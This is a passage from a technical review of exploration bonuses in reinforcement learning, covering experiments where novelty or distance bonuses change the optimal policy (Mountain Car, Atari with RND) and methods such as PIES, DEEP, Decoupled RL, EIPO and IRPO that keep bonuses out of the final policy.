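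They also tested a potential-based version of curiosity, whose bonus depends on changes in how unfamiliar the current state is and in the best prediction accuracy so far. Agents with this bonus found the reward sooner than agents without a bonus, and they did not get stuck at the television.

This experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the others. The bonus is a form of curiosity, the television keeps it from fading, and the agents' high total reward shows that they learned to maximise the mixed objective. The experiment can't show how common such a trap is, because the researchers placed the television next to the starting point and the reward at the far end.

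### A car that avoids its goal

Lidayan and colleagues' last experiment uses *Mountain Car*, a standard task in which a car starts in a valley and must reach a flag on a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to build momentum by first climbing the opposite slope. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps, so any policy that reaches the flag in fewer than 200 steps is better than one that never does.

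They trained PPO agents with four kinds of reward, with ten runs of each:

- The task reward alone.
- The task reward plus 4 times the car's current distance from the lowest point of the valley, in either direction.
- The task reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the current distance as the potential.
- The task reward plus a potential-based bonus, with a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far in training as the potential.

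Early in training, the plain distance reward helped the cars climb higher. But the agents eventually learned to avoid the flag to keep collecting the extra reward. At a distance d from the lowest point, each step gives a total reward of −1 + 4d, which is positive when d is more than 0.25. A car that can keep its average distance above 0.25 therefore gains by continuing until the time limit, because reaching the flag would stop it from collecting more reward.

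Lidayan and colleagues point out that the size of the reward also matters. The flag is about 1 unit from the lowest point, so with a multiplier of 1 instead of 4, no step before the flag would give a positive total reward. The car would then gain nothing by staying away from the flag.

The potential-based reward for current distance did not lead the agents to avoid the flag, but it didn't help them learn either. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the car loses the reward each time it rolls back down, which it has to do to build momentum. Rolling back doesn't lower the greatest distance so far, and agents with a reward based on that distance learned to reach the flag sooner than the others.

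*Mountain Car* shows that the distance reward changed the optimal policy, and the agents' totals confirm that they received more reward by avoiding the flag. But this is not direct evidence about novelty bonuses, because a person designed the distance reward for this particular task, and it never fades, since it depends only on the car's position. In this respect the experiment is closer to the circling bicycle than to RND.

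### A task where the bonus does no harm

The opposite result is also possible. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies TinyReproduce, a task in which an agent must reproduce a dictated sequence of tokens. In a simplified model of the task, the observations arrive on a fixed schedule, and the agent's choices affect only how far it gets through the sequence.

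An agent that gets more tokens right sees everything that a less accurate agent sees, and more. If the bonus is never negative and depends only on the observations so far, the more accurate agent therefore collects at least as much bonus, as well as more task reward. The paper proves that adding such a bonus, at any weight, does not change the optimal policies. When the task reward is sparse, the proof also requires a discount factor above (k − 1)/k for a sequence of k tokens, so above 0.9 for ten tokens.

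The proof doesn't fully cover NovelD, a bonus for moving into less familiar states, because NovelD also depends on the observation that follows the agent's action. NovelD could therefore still have a small effect, at most the size of one first-visit bonus. In the experiments, the differences were no larger than 0.08 in either direction.

The agent can earn more bonus by delaying or giving up the task in DoorKey, Mountain Car and the row with the television, but not in TinyReproduce, where it sees something new only if it continues to do the task correctly.

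## Across many tasks, do bonuses help or hurt?

In two broad comparisons, each on about 60 Atari games, adding a bonus hardly raised the task score on average. Scores were much higher with a bonus in a few games and much lower in others, but the scores alone don't show how many of the losses occurred because the bonus changed the optimal policy.

### One learner on sixty games

Published results for different bonuses are hard to compare, because their inventors used different learning algorithms and different amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow (DQN with several later improvements), and training every agent for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was customary. The first comparison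 covered about a dozen games, and Taïga and colleagues later extended it to 60. All the agents with a bonus also used ε-greedy exploration, so the bonus was the only addition.

The bonuses helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The average score was 5,199 points with RND, 5,028 with a pseudo-count bonus, 2,796 with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and 780 with ε-greedy alone. RND scored only slightly higher than the older pseudo-count, but the choice of learning algorithm seems to have mattered a lot. Rainbow with the pseudo-count scored 5,119 points after 100 million frames, while the DQN agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained for the same number of frames scored 3,439.

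In the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards, the bonuses did no better overall than ε-greedy, and in *Gravitar* they did much worse. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that these games were classed as hard because a DQN agent failed at them, and Rainbow is a stronger learner. They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of a bonus's benefit. Rainbow replays some stored steps more often than others, so it can learn a lot from a rare event without encountering it again.

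Across all 60 games, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. RND's final score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25 games, lower in 34 and equal in one, although many of the differences were small. Noisy networks, which explore by adding learned noise to the agent's network weights without changing the reward, had a higher final score than ε-greedy in 44 games.

That contrast fits the idea that bonuses hurt because they change the reward, and Taïga and colleagues interpreted it this way in 2019. They called bonuses "generally detrimental" in easy games and blamed them for "skewing the reward landscape". But in the easy games they tested, RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module performed about as well as ε-greedy, and only the pseudo-count did worse. The advantage of noisy networks also depends on the learning algorithm, since Chen and colleagues found no consistent improvement from adding them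 to PPO.

The bonuses may have done poorly because their weights suited only *Montezuma's Revenge*. To check this, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and the pseudo-count on five easier games (*Pong*, *Asterix*, *Seaquest*, *Q\*bert* and *Breakout*). Scores rose in those five, but neither bonus did better in other easy games. The retuning was a weak test for RND because it produced the same weight as before, 0.00005. For both bonuses, the best weight was the smallest one tried in the new search, so an even smaller weight might have done better.

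Longer training didn't solve the problem with bonuses either. Ali Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames on a smaller set of games. Scores kept rising in the easy games, with or without a bonus, but most agents levelled off or got worse in the hard ones. According to the paper's abstract, no method benefited in the hard games, but the results section lists RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* as an exception. If a slowly fading bonus were the only problem, five times as much training should have helped. The researchers suspect that the bonus may instead collapse once an agent stops making progress, leaving only ε-greedy exploration, which is too weak to find anything new.

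### The same question with another learner

Chen and colleagues compared RND with training on the task reward alone in 61 games, using PPO and at least five runs per game. They used the single bonus weight that worked best across games. They estimated the probability that a randomly chosen run with RND beats a randomly chosen run without it in the same game, counting a tie as half. Averaged over the games, this probability was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52).

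Although this figure is close to one half, RND has large effects on individual games, in both directions. In *Venture* the average score rose from 102 to 1,150. In *James Bond* it fell from 13,416 to 3,972, and in *Elevator Action* from 45,704 to 9,778. The figure doesn't reflect the size of these changes because it measures only how often RND wins.

Averages of the scores themselves can mislead even more. Chen and colleagues list 30 games in which PPO scored higher with an RND bonus than with the task reward alone. After a random policy's score is subtracted from both, the ratio of the higher score to the lower has a mean of 385 across these games but a median of 1.22. Nearly all of the mean comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where PPO scored 0.2 without the bonus and 2,280 with it. That game's ratio of about 11,400 adds 380 to the average over 30 games.

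Chen and colleagues then tried five bonus weights in each of six games, making the bonus anywhere from much smaller to much larger than the task reward. No weight worked consistently, partly because the size of the rewards varies greatly between games. The bonus and task reward were about equal at a weight of 5 in *Venture*, 23 in *James Bond* and 388 in the racing game *Enduro*. But adjusting for size didn't solve the problem, because making the two equal greatly improved RND's score in *James Bond* and lowered it in *Yars' Revenge*. Their own algorithm, which adjusts the balance during training, beat training on the task reward alone more reliably.

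The *James Bond* result is hard to explain by a changed optimum. Agents with a weight of 50 did better there than agents with a weight of 0.1, although researchers class the game as easy to explore. Suppose the bonus were a fixed function, and let R₁ and B₁ be the task return and the bonus return of the policy that is best at weight λ₁, and R₂ and B₂ those of the policy that is best at a larger weight λ₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

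$$R_1 + \lambda_1 B_1 \ge R_2 + \lambda_1 B_2, \qquad R_2 + \lambda_2 B_2 \ge R_1 + \lambda_2 B_1$$

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≥ 0, so B₂ ≥ B₁. The first line then gives R₁ ≥ R₂. Raising the weight of a fixed bonus therefore cannot raise the task return of the optimal policy. The RND bonus changes during training, so this doesn't prove anything about *James Bond*, but it suggests that the agents with the small weight had some other problem, such as too little exploration.

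Poor balance between the task reward and the bonus explains part of the losses. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of RND that divides the task reward by a running estimate of how much it varies. This version scored 13,474 in *James Bond*, level with training without a bonus, and 21,409 in *Time Pilot*, compared with 9,181 for plain RND. Across all the games, it did only slightly better than plain RND.

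### What a low score can mean

Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven results on Atari to the bias of the mixed objective. This is an inference, because low scores could also come from slow learning, an agent that gets stuck, or a badly chosen bonus weight.

The scores during training narrow this down a little. The table shows the average score after different numbers of frames for three of the worst results from Ali Taïga and colleagues.

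| Game and bonus | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million | ε-greedy at 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robotank*, pseudo-count | 1.8 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 64.7 |
| *Chopper Command*, RND | 914 | 2,087 | 2,306 | 2,675 | 12,578 |
| *Enduro*, Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 1,727 | 1,683 | 238 | 32 | 2,153 |

In *Robotank* the agent was still catching up when training ended, which fits slow learning or a bonus that was still fading. In *Chopper Command* the agent hardly improved after 50 million frames, so it could have been stuck, or it could have been maximising a combined reward that favoured something other than the score. *Enduro* looks most like a changed optimum, because the agent learned to race and then stopped, which slow learning can't explain. Chen and colleagues also describe this bonus as steeply at odds with the task reward in *Enduro*. A breakdown in training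 could produce the same pattern, and only the agent's total reward, meaning task reward plus bonus, would distinguish the two explanations. If the total kept rising while the score fell, the agent was getting better at maximising the combined reward.

Comparing learners gives another clue. If RND changed the optimal policy in a particular game, one might expect it to do harm there whichever algorithm did the learning. Yet the two studies often disagree about the same game:

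| Game | Rainbow, ε-greedy | Rainbow with RND | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chopper Command* | 12,578 | 2,675 | 8,225 | 9,466 |
| *Up 'n Down* | 38,976 | 22,559 | 276,885 | 317,426 |
| *James Bond* | 722 | 840 | 13,416 | 3,972 |
| *Yars' Revenge* | 44,143 | 56,794 | 92,556 | 73,411 |

In 32 games, RND raised the average final score in one study and lowered it in the other. The two studies agreed on the direction of the effect in only about 25 games. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the studies also used different bonus weights and amounts of training. Still, so little agreement makes it unlikely that the game and the type of bonus alone determine whether a bonus helps or hurts.

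*Gravitar* shows why a comparison without a bonus matters. With Rainbow, ε-greedy scored 1,999 points, and every bonus method scored 1,442 or less. Noisy networks, which don't change the reward, scored only 1,338, so the changed reward may not explain the bonus methods' lower scores.

Both studies date from 2022 or earlier, though Lidayan and colleagues still cited the Atari comparison in 2025 as evidence that added rewards can affect performance in unexpected ways. The comparison is a poor guide to tasks whose layout changes every episode. When Henaff and colleagues tested that change, a lifetime bonus went from the best choice to useless. The comparison may also be a poor guide to newer agents, because much of the apparent benefit of bonuses disappeared when Rainbow replaced DQN.

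### When the wrong reward works better

The Rainbow agents without a bonus weren't maximising the game score either. The usual Atari set-up clips every task reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so a ten-point target gives the same reward as a thousand-point one. Researchers accept this distortion because it lets the same settings work in games with very different scores. This suggests that changing the optimum isn't always a fault, because an agent that can't find the best policy anyway may do better with a reward that differs from the true one.

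Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) made this objection precise in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*. They separate the reward r that the agent learns from and the fitness F by which its designer judges it. F assigns a number to the agent's whole history h, including everything it did while it was still learning. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness for a given agent A over a range of environments E:

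$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim A(r),\,E}\,[F(h)]$$

The candidate rewards include fitness itself, so the optimal reward can't do worse than the fitness reward. It can do better if the agent has limits that another reward compensates for.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3-by-3 grid. The rows are corridors that connect at the left and are closed at the right. There is always one worm, at the closed end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the closed end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see the worm only when they are in the same cell. It lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

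The bird builds a model of the grid from experience and plans the best course under that model at every step. But it treats its current view as the complete state, so it can't remember which ends it has just checked. The model keeps predicting food where the bird has found it before, and the bird gets stuck. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.09 worms in its life across 200 environments, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random.

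Singh and colleagues then added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 if the bird repeats the action immediately and close to 1 if it hasn't taken the action for a long time. With the best mix of the two rewards, the bird ate 408.7 worms. This mix weights eating by 0.147 and the bonus by 0.989, so λ is about 6.7.

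This bonus never fades, by design. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping couldn't have replaced it. The bird already follows the optimal policy for its faulty model, so it needs a reward that changes which policy is optimal, and shaping doesn't do that.

The experiment is convincing for this bird, but it doesn't show that the reward is the best thing to change. A bird that remembered which ends it had checked would need about 8.7 steps per worm and could eat roughly 1,150 worms in its life, so the bonus makes up for only part of the missing memory.

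We also can't tell from the argument which reward is better than the true one. In another experiment, an agent had to open boxes to get food. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions and judged each by how much the agent ate. The best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. Some others made it open boxes even more often but eat less of the food inside. They accept the usual advice that designers shouldn't put their hunches about how to solve a task into the reward, and they found their good rewards through an extensive search. RND on Atari has had much less tuning of this kind. Chen and colleagues chose the single bonus weight that worked best across their games, and on average it did no better than a weight of zero.

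### Information and opportunity

When does a limited learner need a bonus, and when has the need passed? Lidayan and colleagues offer a way to decide. They describe the agent's situation by its current state s together with its history h, everything it has observed so far. V\*(s, h) is the task return that an ideal learner would expect from there, allowing for what it will still learn. If h₀ is the history at the very beginning, before the agent has learned anything, this value splits into two parts:

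$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}$$

The value of opportunity is the state's value to a learner that has not learned anything yet, and the value of information is the rest of the total value.

Suppose an agent stands between two rooms, each ten steps away, and a goal worth 1 is equally likely to be in either. With γ = 0.99, an agent that hasn't looked in either room gets 0.914 if the goal is in the first room it tries and 0.747 if it has to come back and try the other. The average, 0.830, is the value of opportunity. If the agent has already looked into one room and come back, it knows where the goal is and can expect 0.914, so what it learned is worth 0.083.

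Most learning algorithms leave the value of information out. Lidayan and colleagues explain that methods such as Q-learning and PPO choose actions roughly as if the agent's present beliefs were final, so they see no benefit in an action that only teaches the agent something. A bonus can supply the missing part. How much it helps depends on which actions the agent then takes, because its expected loss compared with the ideal learner is

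$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t,h_t) - Q^*(s_t,h_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

Each term is the value the agent gives up by choosing the action it did at that step. The reward used in training doesn't appear in this formula, so a reward that differs from the task's does no harm as long as it leads to good actions. This supports Singh and colleagues' objection but also limits it. Once the agent has learned everything that could improve its return, further observations have no value, so the loss grows whenever a bonus draws the agent away from its best action.

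A variation on the worm experiment shows how the same bonus can help or hurt. In the original grid, every meal makes the bird's knowledge out of date, so the bird always has something useful to find out. Suppose instead that the worm grew back at once in the same cell. A bird that stayed to keep eating would earn 0.147 per step and no bonus, because it would be repeating the same action. Touring the grid would earn nearly 0.989 per step, so the reward that was best in the original grid would now favour leaving an endless supply of food.

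Most of the tasks in which bonuses clearly changed the optimum are like the second grid. In Lidayan and colleagues' task with a hundred levers, the rewarded lever never moves, and neither does the flag in *Mountain Car*. An agent needs help to find the lever or flag, but gains nothing from a bonus that keeps rewarding variety or distance afterwards.

It can be hard to tell when exploration is complete, as Chen and colleagues note, because the maximum reward is often unknown. An agent that has stopped improving on *Montezuma's Revenge* may have missed half the pyramid's rooms, which is a reason to keep some bonus in training. But unfinished exploration doesn't justify every bonus. The RND agents that jumped back and forth over a skull still had rooms to discover, and repeating the jump didn't help them reach those rooms.

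The excuse is even weaker after training ends. If the designer stops updating the agent's networks, the agent's observations can no longer improve its policy, although an agent with memory can still use them to learn the layout of the current episode. Exploring is then worthwhile only if the task itself requires a search, as the bird's does. An agent that has learned the way to a fixed goal no longer needs the bonus, but a policy trained on the mixed objective may still take the detours that the bonus rewarded.

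## Can the bonus be kept out of the final policy?

An agent can explore with a bonus and still finish with a policy that has no incentive to take detours for it. The bonus can fade out on a schedule, or one policy can explore with the bonus while a second learns from the task reward alone. The agent may still miss the task-optimal policy, because the bonus can fade too early or, with two policies, because the second has to learn from data the first collected.

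### Turning the bonus down on a schedule

The most obvious remedy is to lower the bonus weight λ during training. Chen and colleagues tested this on Atari with Decay-RND, which lowers λ linearly, as DQN agents usually lower ε. Decay-RND did better than plain RND, but it also rescaled the task reward. Compared with an agent that used the same rescaling and a constant λ, it had a higher mean score in 29 games and a lower one in 28, so the schedule seems to have contributed little on average. In *Elevator Action*, the schedule raised the score from 12,121 to 19,251, still far below the 45,704 of an agent without a bonus. In *Battle Zone*, it lowered the score from 72,117 to 61,939.

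Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) also uses a schedule, but it never adds the extra reward to the task reward. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, designed it for advice from a person or another agent, in the form of any reward function they like. A novelty bonus could take the place of the advice. The agent learns two sets of values from the same steps: Q(s, a) for the task reward and Φ(s, a) for the advice. It then takes the action that maximises

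$$Q(s,a) + \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes.

Suppose that heading for the goal has a task value of 0.9 and an advice value of 1, while wandering has a task value of 0.7 and an advice value of 5. With ξ = 1 the totals are 1.9 and 5.7, so the agent wanders. It switches to the goal once ξ drops below 0.05, which happens after about 190 episodes if ξ reaches zero after 200. Once ξ is zero, bad advice can no longer affect the agent's choices, and the learning algorithm's usual convergence guarantees apply as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

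Behboudian and colleagues developed PIES after finding a flaw in an earlier method that learned a potential from advice during training. The potential's current value shifts the Q-values, so the agent can settle on a worse policy even if the potential starts at zero, which the method's inventors believed would preserve the optimal policy. In a corrected version, good advice no longer sped up learning. With PIES, agents learned faster from good advice and still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading.

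The weak point is the schedule for reducing ξ. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too early. With a novelty bonus, the designer would have to guess in advance how long the agent needs to find the reward. If ξ reaches zero before the agent finds it, the agent can only explore randomly.

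### One policy to explore, another for the task

Training two policies at the same time avoids this guess. In Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies (DEEP), the method of Whitney and colleagues, the task policy learns from the task reward alone and the exploration policy learns from the bonus alone. While collecting data, the agent combines them by multiplying their probabilities for each action:

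$$\pi_{\text{act}}(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{task}}(a|s)\,\pi_{\text{explore}}(a|s)$$

If the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the exploration policy gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the agent takes them with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. The middle action is the most likely because neither policy gives it a low probability. After training, the agent uses only the task policy.

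Using two policies also lets the exploration policy learn quickly without disturbing the task policy. DEEP gives the exploration policy a higher learning rate and more updates per step. It sets the initial value of an untried action as if the action led to a whole episode of new states. The learned value gradually replaces this initial value as the action's count rises.

Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP on four simulated control tasks and on a harder version of each, with a sparse reward and a narrower range of starting positions. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that keeps its policy partly random, and with SAC trained on the task reward plus a bonus. Each result comes from eight runs. On the original tasks, adding the bonus made SAC much worse on two and made no difference on the other two. On the harder versions, it helped on two and hurt on the other two.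 DEEP did at least as well as SAC on every task and learned much faster on the harder ones.

In a further test, Whitney and colleagues trained an agent that estimated the values of the task reward and the bonus separately but used a single policy to maximise their sum. It never did better than the ordinary agent with a bonus, which showed that separating the policies matters. RND also estimates the two values separately, but separate estimates alone probably don't protect it from the bias.

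Separate policies can also help an agent leave a mediocre solution. In a long corridor with a reward of at most 0.1 near the start and a reward of 1 at the far end, SAC converged on the nearby reward, while DEEP found it and then moved on to the larger one. But when the only goal was a tiny area close to the start, SAC found it sooner because its random movements kept the agent nearby, while DEEP explored farther away.

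### Learning from another policy's data

Schäfer and colleagues separate the policies further in Decoupled RL. Their exploration policy maximises the mixed objective and takes all the actions. The task policy learns only from the record of those actions, which includes the steps that reach the reward. If the task policy collected its own data in a sparse-reward task, it would have little to learn from because it would rarely reach the reward.

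Learning this way can make the task policy's value estimates inaccurate when the two policies prefer different actions. Suppose an action's true value is 0.2, but the task policy's network estimates it at 1.0 because the exploration policy rarely takes that action. Q-learning then spreads the error to earlier states. An agent that followed its own estimates would try the action and correct the error, but the task policy never acts during training, so the error can remain.

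Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy's action probabilities directly, must weight each step by the task policy's probability of the action divided by the exploration policy's. This weighting was unstable in Schäfer and colleagues' experiments. Very small ratios also waste data. If the exploration policy takes an action 90% of the time and the task policy would take it 1% of the time, each example of that action gets a weight of only about 0.01.

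They tested Decoupled RL on two kinds of task. In DeepSea, the agent moves down one row of a square grid at each step and must go right every time to reach the reward. In Hallway, it walks along a corridor to a goal and must then stay there to collect more reward. Some versions add an equally long stretch of empty corridor beyond the goal. The table shows average returns over all of training, from five runs. Where a method uses a bonus, it is count-based. A2C is a policy-gradient algorithm.

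| Task | A2C, no bonus | A2C with bonus | Separate A2C task policy | Separate DQN task policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea, 20 rows | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea, 24 rows | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Hallway, goal 10 cells away, 10 beyond | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Hallway, goal 20 cells away, 20 beyond | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
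| Hallway, goal 30 cells away, 30 beyond | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Separating the policies did not help consistently. The DQN task policy did well in DeepSea but failed in Hallway, where it earned less than an agent that only walks left. Even the better Hallway results were far from the best possible. In the shortest corridor, an agent that reaches the goal and then steps back and forth beside it earns 0.85, while one that reaches the goal and stays there can earn about 1.8. Most agents learned to step back and forth. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that agents rarely discover the benefit of staying because each step of waiting carries a small penalty. A task policy trained to maximise the right reward can therefore still learn suboptimal behaviour.

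The clearer benefit of a separate task policy was that the bonus weight mattered less. Schäfer and colleagues tried nine weights between 0.01 and 100. In DeepSea with ten rows, both kinds of separate task policy in the table came close to the optimal return at almost every weight, while ordinary agents did badly at large weights. In Hallway, every method still depended on the weight, and none learned much at the extremes.

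To stop the policies from drifting apart, Schäfer and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{task}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{task}}(a|s) - \log \pi_{\text{explore}}(a|s)\big]$$

The penalty kept the policies close and made the task policy's returns steadier, even when the exploration policy learned from the bonus alone. The task policy's objective does not change if the penalty applies only to the exploration policy. But a penalty on the task policy pushes it to imitate a policy that seeks the bonus, so the bonus can affect the final policy again.

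### Many weights, or no bonus to maximise

The same idea extends to more than two policies. Never Give Up trains a family of policies with different bonus weights, including one with a weight of zero. The policies with large weights explore, and the zero-weight policy can learn the task from what they find. Agent57 adds a controller that learns which policy should act, so the agent can shift between exploring and collecting reward during training (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026, *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*).

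Training a family of policies with different bonus weights reduces the need to find one good λ in advance, but it spreads training over many policies. Whitney and colleagues note that Never Give Up is designed for a high final score rather than fast learning, and that early in training it learns no faster than an agent without its bonus. The policy with a weight of zero also learns partly from the other policies' data, so it has the same difficulties as the task policy in Decoupled RL.

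Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to prevent detachment. It uses novelty to choose which archived state to return to and explore from, instead of adding novelty to the reward. In the original version, a second stage trains a policy to match or improve on the best route found. Training begins near the end of the route and moves the starting point back step by step, as in Salimans and Chen's method for learning from a demonstration. This policy learns from the game score, so no novelty bonus distorts it.

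Go-Explore needs a reliable way back to the archived states. The original version restores saved game states, which is impossible for a robot in a real building. A later version instead learns a policy for returning to them, which takes more training. In either version, the designer must also decide which screens count as the same state.

### Making task reward a constraint

The agent could also keep pursuing the bonus as long as this does not cost it any task reward. Chen and colleagues write this as a constraint on the mixed policy π:

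$$\max_{\pi} J_\lambda(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_0(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_0(\pi')$$

If an algorithm could require the final policy to achieve exactly the best possible task return, the bonus could only break ties between task-optimal policies. But nobody knows that return before solving the task. Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) therefore trains a second policy, π_T, on the task reward and uses its return as a benchmark.

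The next step is to replace the constraint with a price. A Lagrange multiplier α, which is never negative, charges the mixed policy for each unit of task return by which it falls short of the benchmark:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) - \alpha\,\big[J_0(\pi_T) - J_0(\pi)\big]$$

J_λ already includes the task reward once, so collecting the terms for π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big((1+\alpha)\,r_t + \lambda\,b_t\big)\right] - \alpha\,J_0(\pi_T)$$

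For the mixed policy, this is equivalent to a bonus weight of λ/(1 + α). Chen and colleagues start with α = 0.5, which reduces the weight to two-thirds of λ. Raising α to 9 would reduce it to a tenth of λ.

The full problem is to choose π to maximise this expression, π_T to minimise it and α to minimise the result. Since the expression subtracts π_T's return, minimising it over π_T means earning as much task reward as possible. The derivative with respect to α is the difference between the two task returns, which gives the update

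$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big[J_0(\pi) - J_0(\pi_T)\big]$$

with a small step size β. If the bonus causes the mixed policy to earn less task reward than the benchmark, α rises and the bonus loses influence. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls and the bonus gains influence.

Training then alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy acts and the task policy learns from its steps. In the other, the roles are reversed. EIPO switches stages when the current one stops improving its objective, and updates α after each stage that trains the mixed policy. Switching at every iteration worked worse, perhaps because neither policy had enough time to learn.

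In the first stage, the task policy learns from

$$\alpha\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where V is the mixed policy's value function. The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. In exact form they do not change which task policy is best, but they pass on information about where the mixed policy expects to find reward. In practice each policy learns from the other's steps, so EIPO relies on the two staying similar. It uses PPO's limit on the probability ratio to keep their differences from distorting the updates.

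The benchmark is the task policy's score, so a weak task policy sets a low benchmark. Before either policy has found any task reward, there is no shortfall, so the bonus can drive exploration freely. But if the task policy is stuck at a mediocre score, the mixed policy only has to match that score to satisfy the constraint.

### How well the constraint works

In Chen and colleagues' corridor game with the moving dots, α behaved as intended. It fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. On Atari, α rose over training in most games but fell in some. In *Carnival*, for example, it fell near the end, just as the score jumped. A schedule that only lowers the bonus could not have made that adjustment.

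Across 61 games, a run with EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating a run with task reward alone (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), while a run with plain RND had a 0.49 probability of doing so. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating Decay-RND. EIPO still did better than RND when Chen and colleagues tuned RND's bonus weight separately for each of six games.

Chen and colleagues state that EIPO matched or beat training without a bonus in every game, but in their table of mean scores, EIPO scored lower in 12 games. Most of these differences are small, and one of the largest is a drop of about 14% in *Amidar*.

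They also compared the methods on the 30 games where RND had beaten task reward alone. Here a score of 1 matches the performance of PPO without a bonus. The two-policy baseline is their adaptation of Decoupled RL, which has a penalty to keep the policies similar but no constraint on task reward.

| Method | Mean score (95% interval) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 384.57 (86 to 757) | 1.22 |
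| Decay-RND | 383.83 (84 to 753) | 1.04 |
| Two-policy baseline | 1.54 (1.09 to 2.12) | 1.00 |
| EIPO | 435.56 (109 to 875) | 1.13 |

Each large mean again comes almost entirely from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where EIPO scored 2,485 and the two-policy baseline scored 0. That zero is enough to explain the baseline's low mean. In *Phoenix*, the baseline had the highest score of any method. RND has a higher median than EIPO, but the comparison favours RND because it includes only games in which RND had done well. The results therefore suggest that EIPO keeps much of RND's benefit in these games, but they do not suggest that it improves on RND.

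EIPO was less reliable with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, so the curiosity bonus rewards dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss in performance. In *Enduro*, where the bonus conflicts even more strongly with the score, performance remained poor, and Chen and colleagues explain that EIPO cannot switch the bonus off completely. The bonus's weight, λ/(1 + α), is above zero for any finite α. Chen and colleagues also used the settings they had chosen for RND, so a different starting value or step size for α might have worked better.

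### Exploring from a better starting point

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, use intrinsic rewards without adding them to the task reward. Their algorithm, IRPO, starts with a base policy and makes several copies of it. Each copy receives five updates on a different intrinsic reward and then plays the task. IRPO works out how a small change to the base policy would have changed the copy's task return, and updates the base policy accordingly. If θ stands for the base policy's parameters and θ̃ for those of a copy after N updates, the chain rule gives

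$$\nabla_\theta J_0(\tilde\theta) = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial \tilde\theta^{(j+1)}}{\partial \tilde\theta^{(j)}}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\tilde\theta} J_0(\tilde\theta)$$

The product measures how a change at the start carries through the updates. Copies that earn more task reward get more weight, and after the first tenth of training only the best copy has any weight.

The base policy therefore learns to be a good starting point for exploration. In a simplified version of Cho and Tran's illustration, a policy is a single number, the task-optimal policy is 0 and the intrinsic reward is highest at −2. Suppose each update moves the policy a fifth of the way towards −2. The base policy then settles at about 4.1, because five updates from there end at 0. The intrinsic reward still shapes the final policy, but the base policy offsets its effect.

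This works only if five updates from some starting point lead to the task-optimal policy, and Cho and Tran don't guarantee that such a starting point exists. They tried to remove this limitation by switching to ordinary training on the task reward once the agent had begun to earn some, but performance fell whether the switch was sudden or gradual. The illustration may explain why. Ordinary training would move the base policy from 4.1 to 0, and five exploratory updates from 0 would overshoot to about −1.3.

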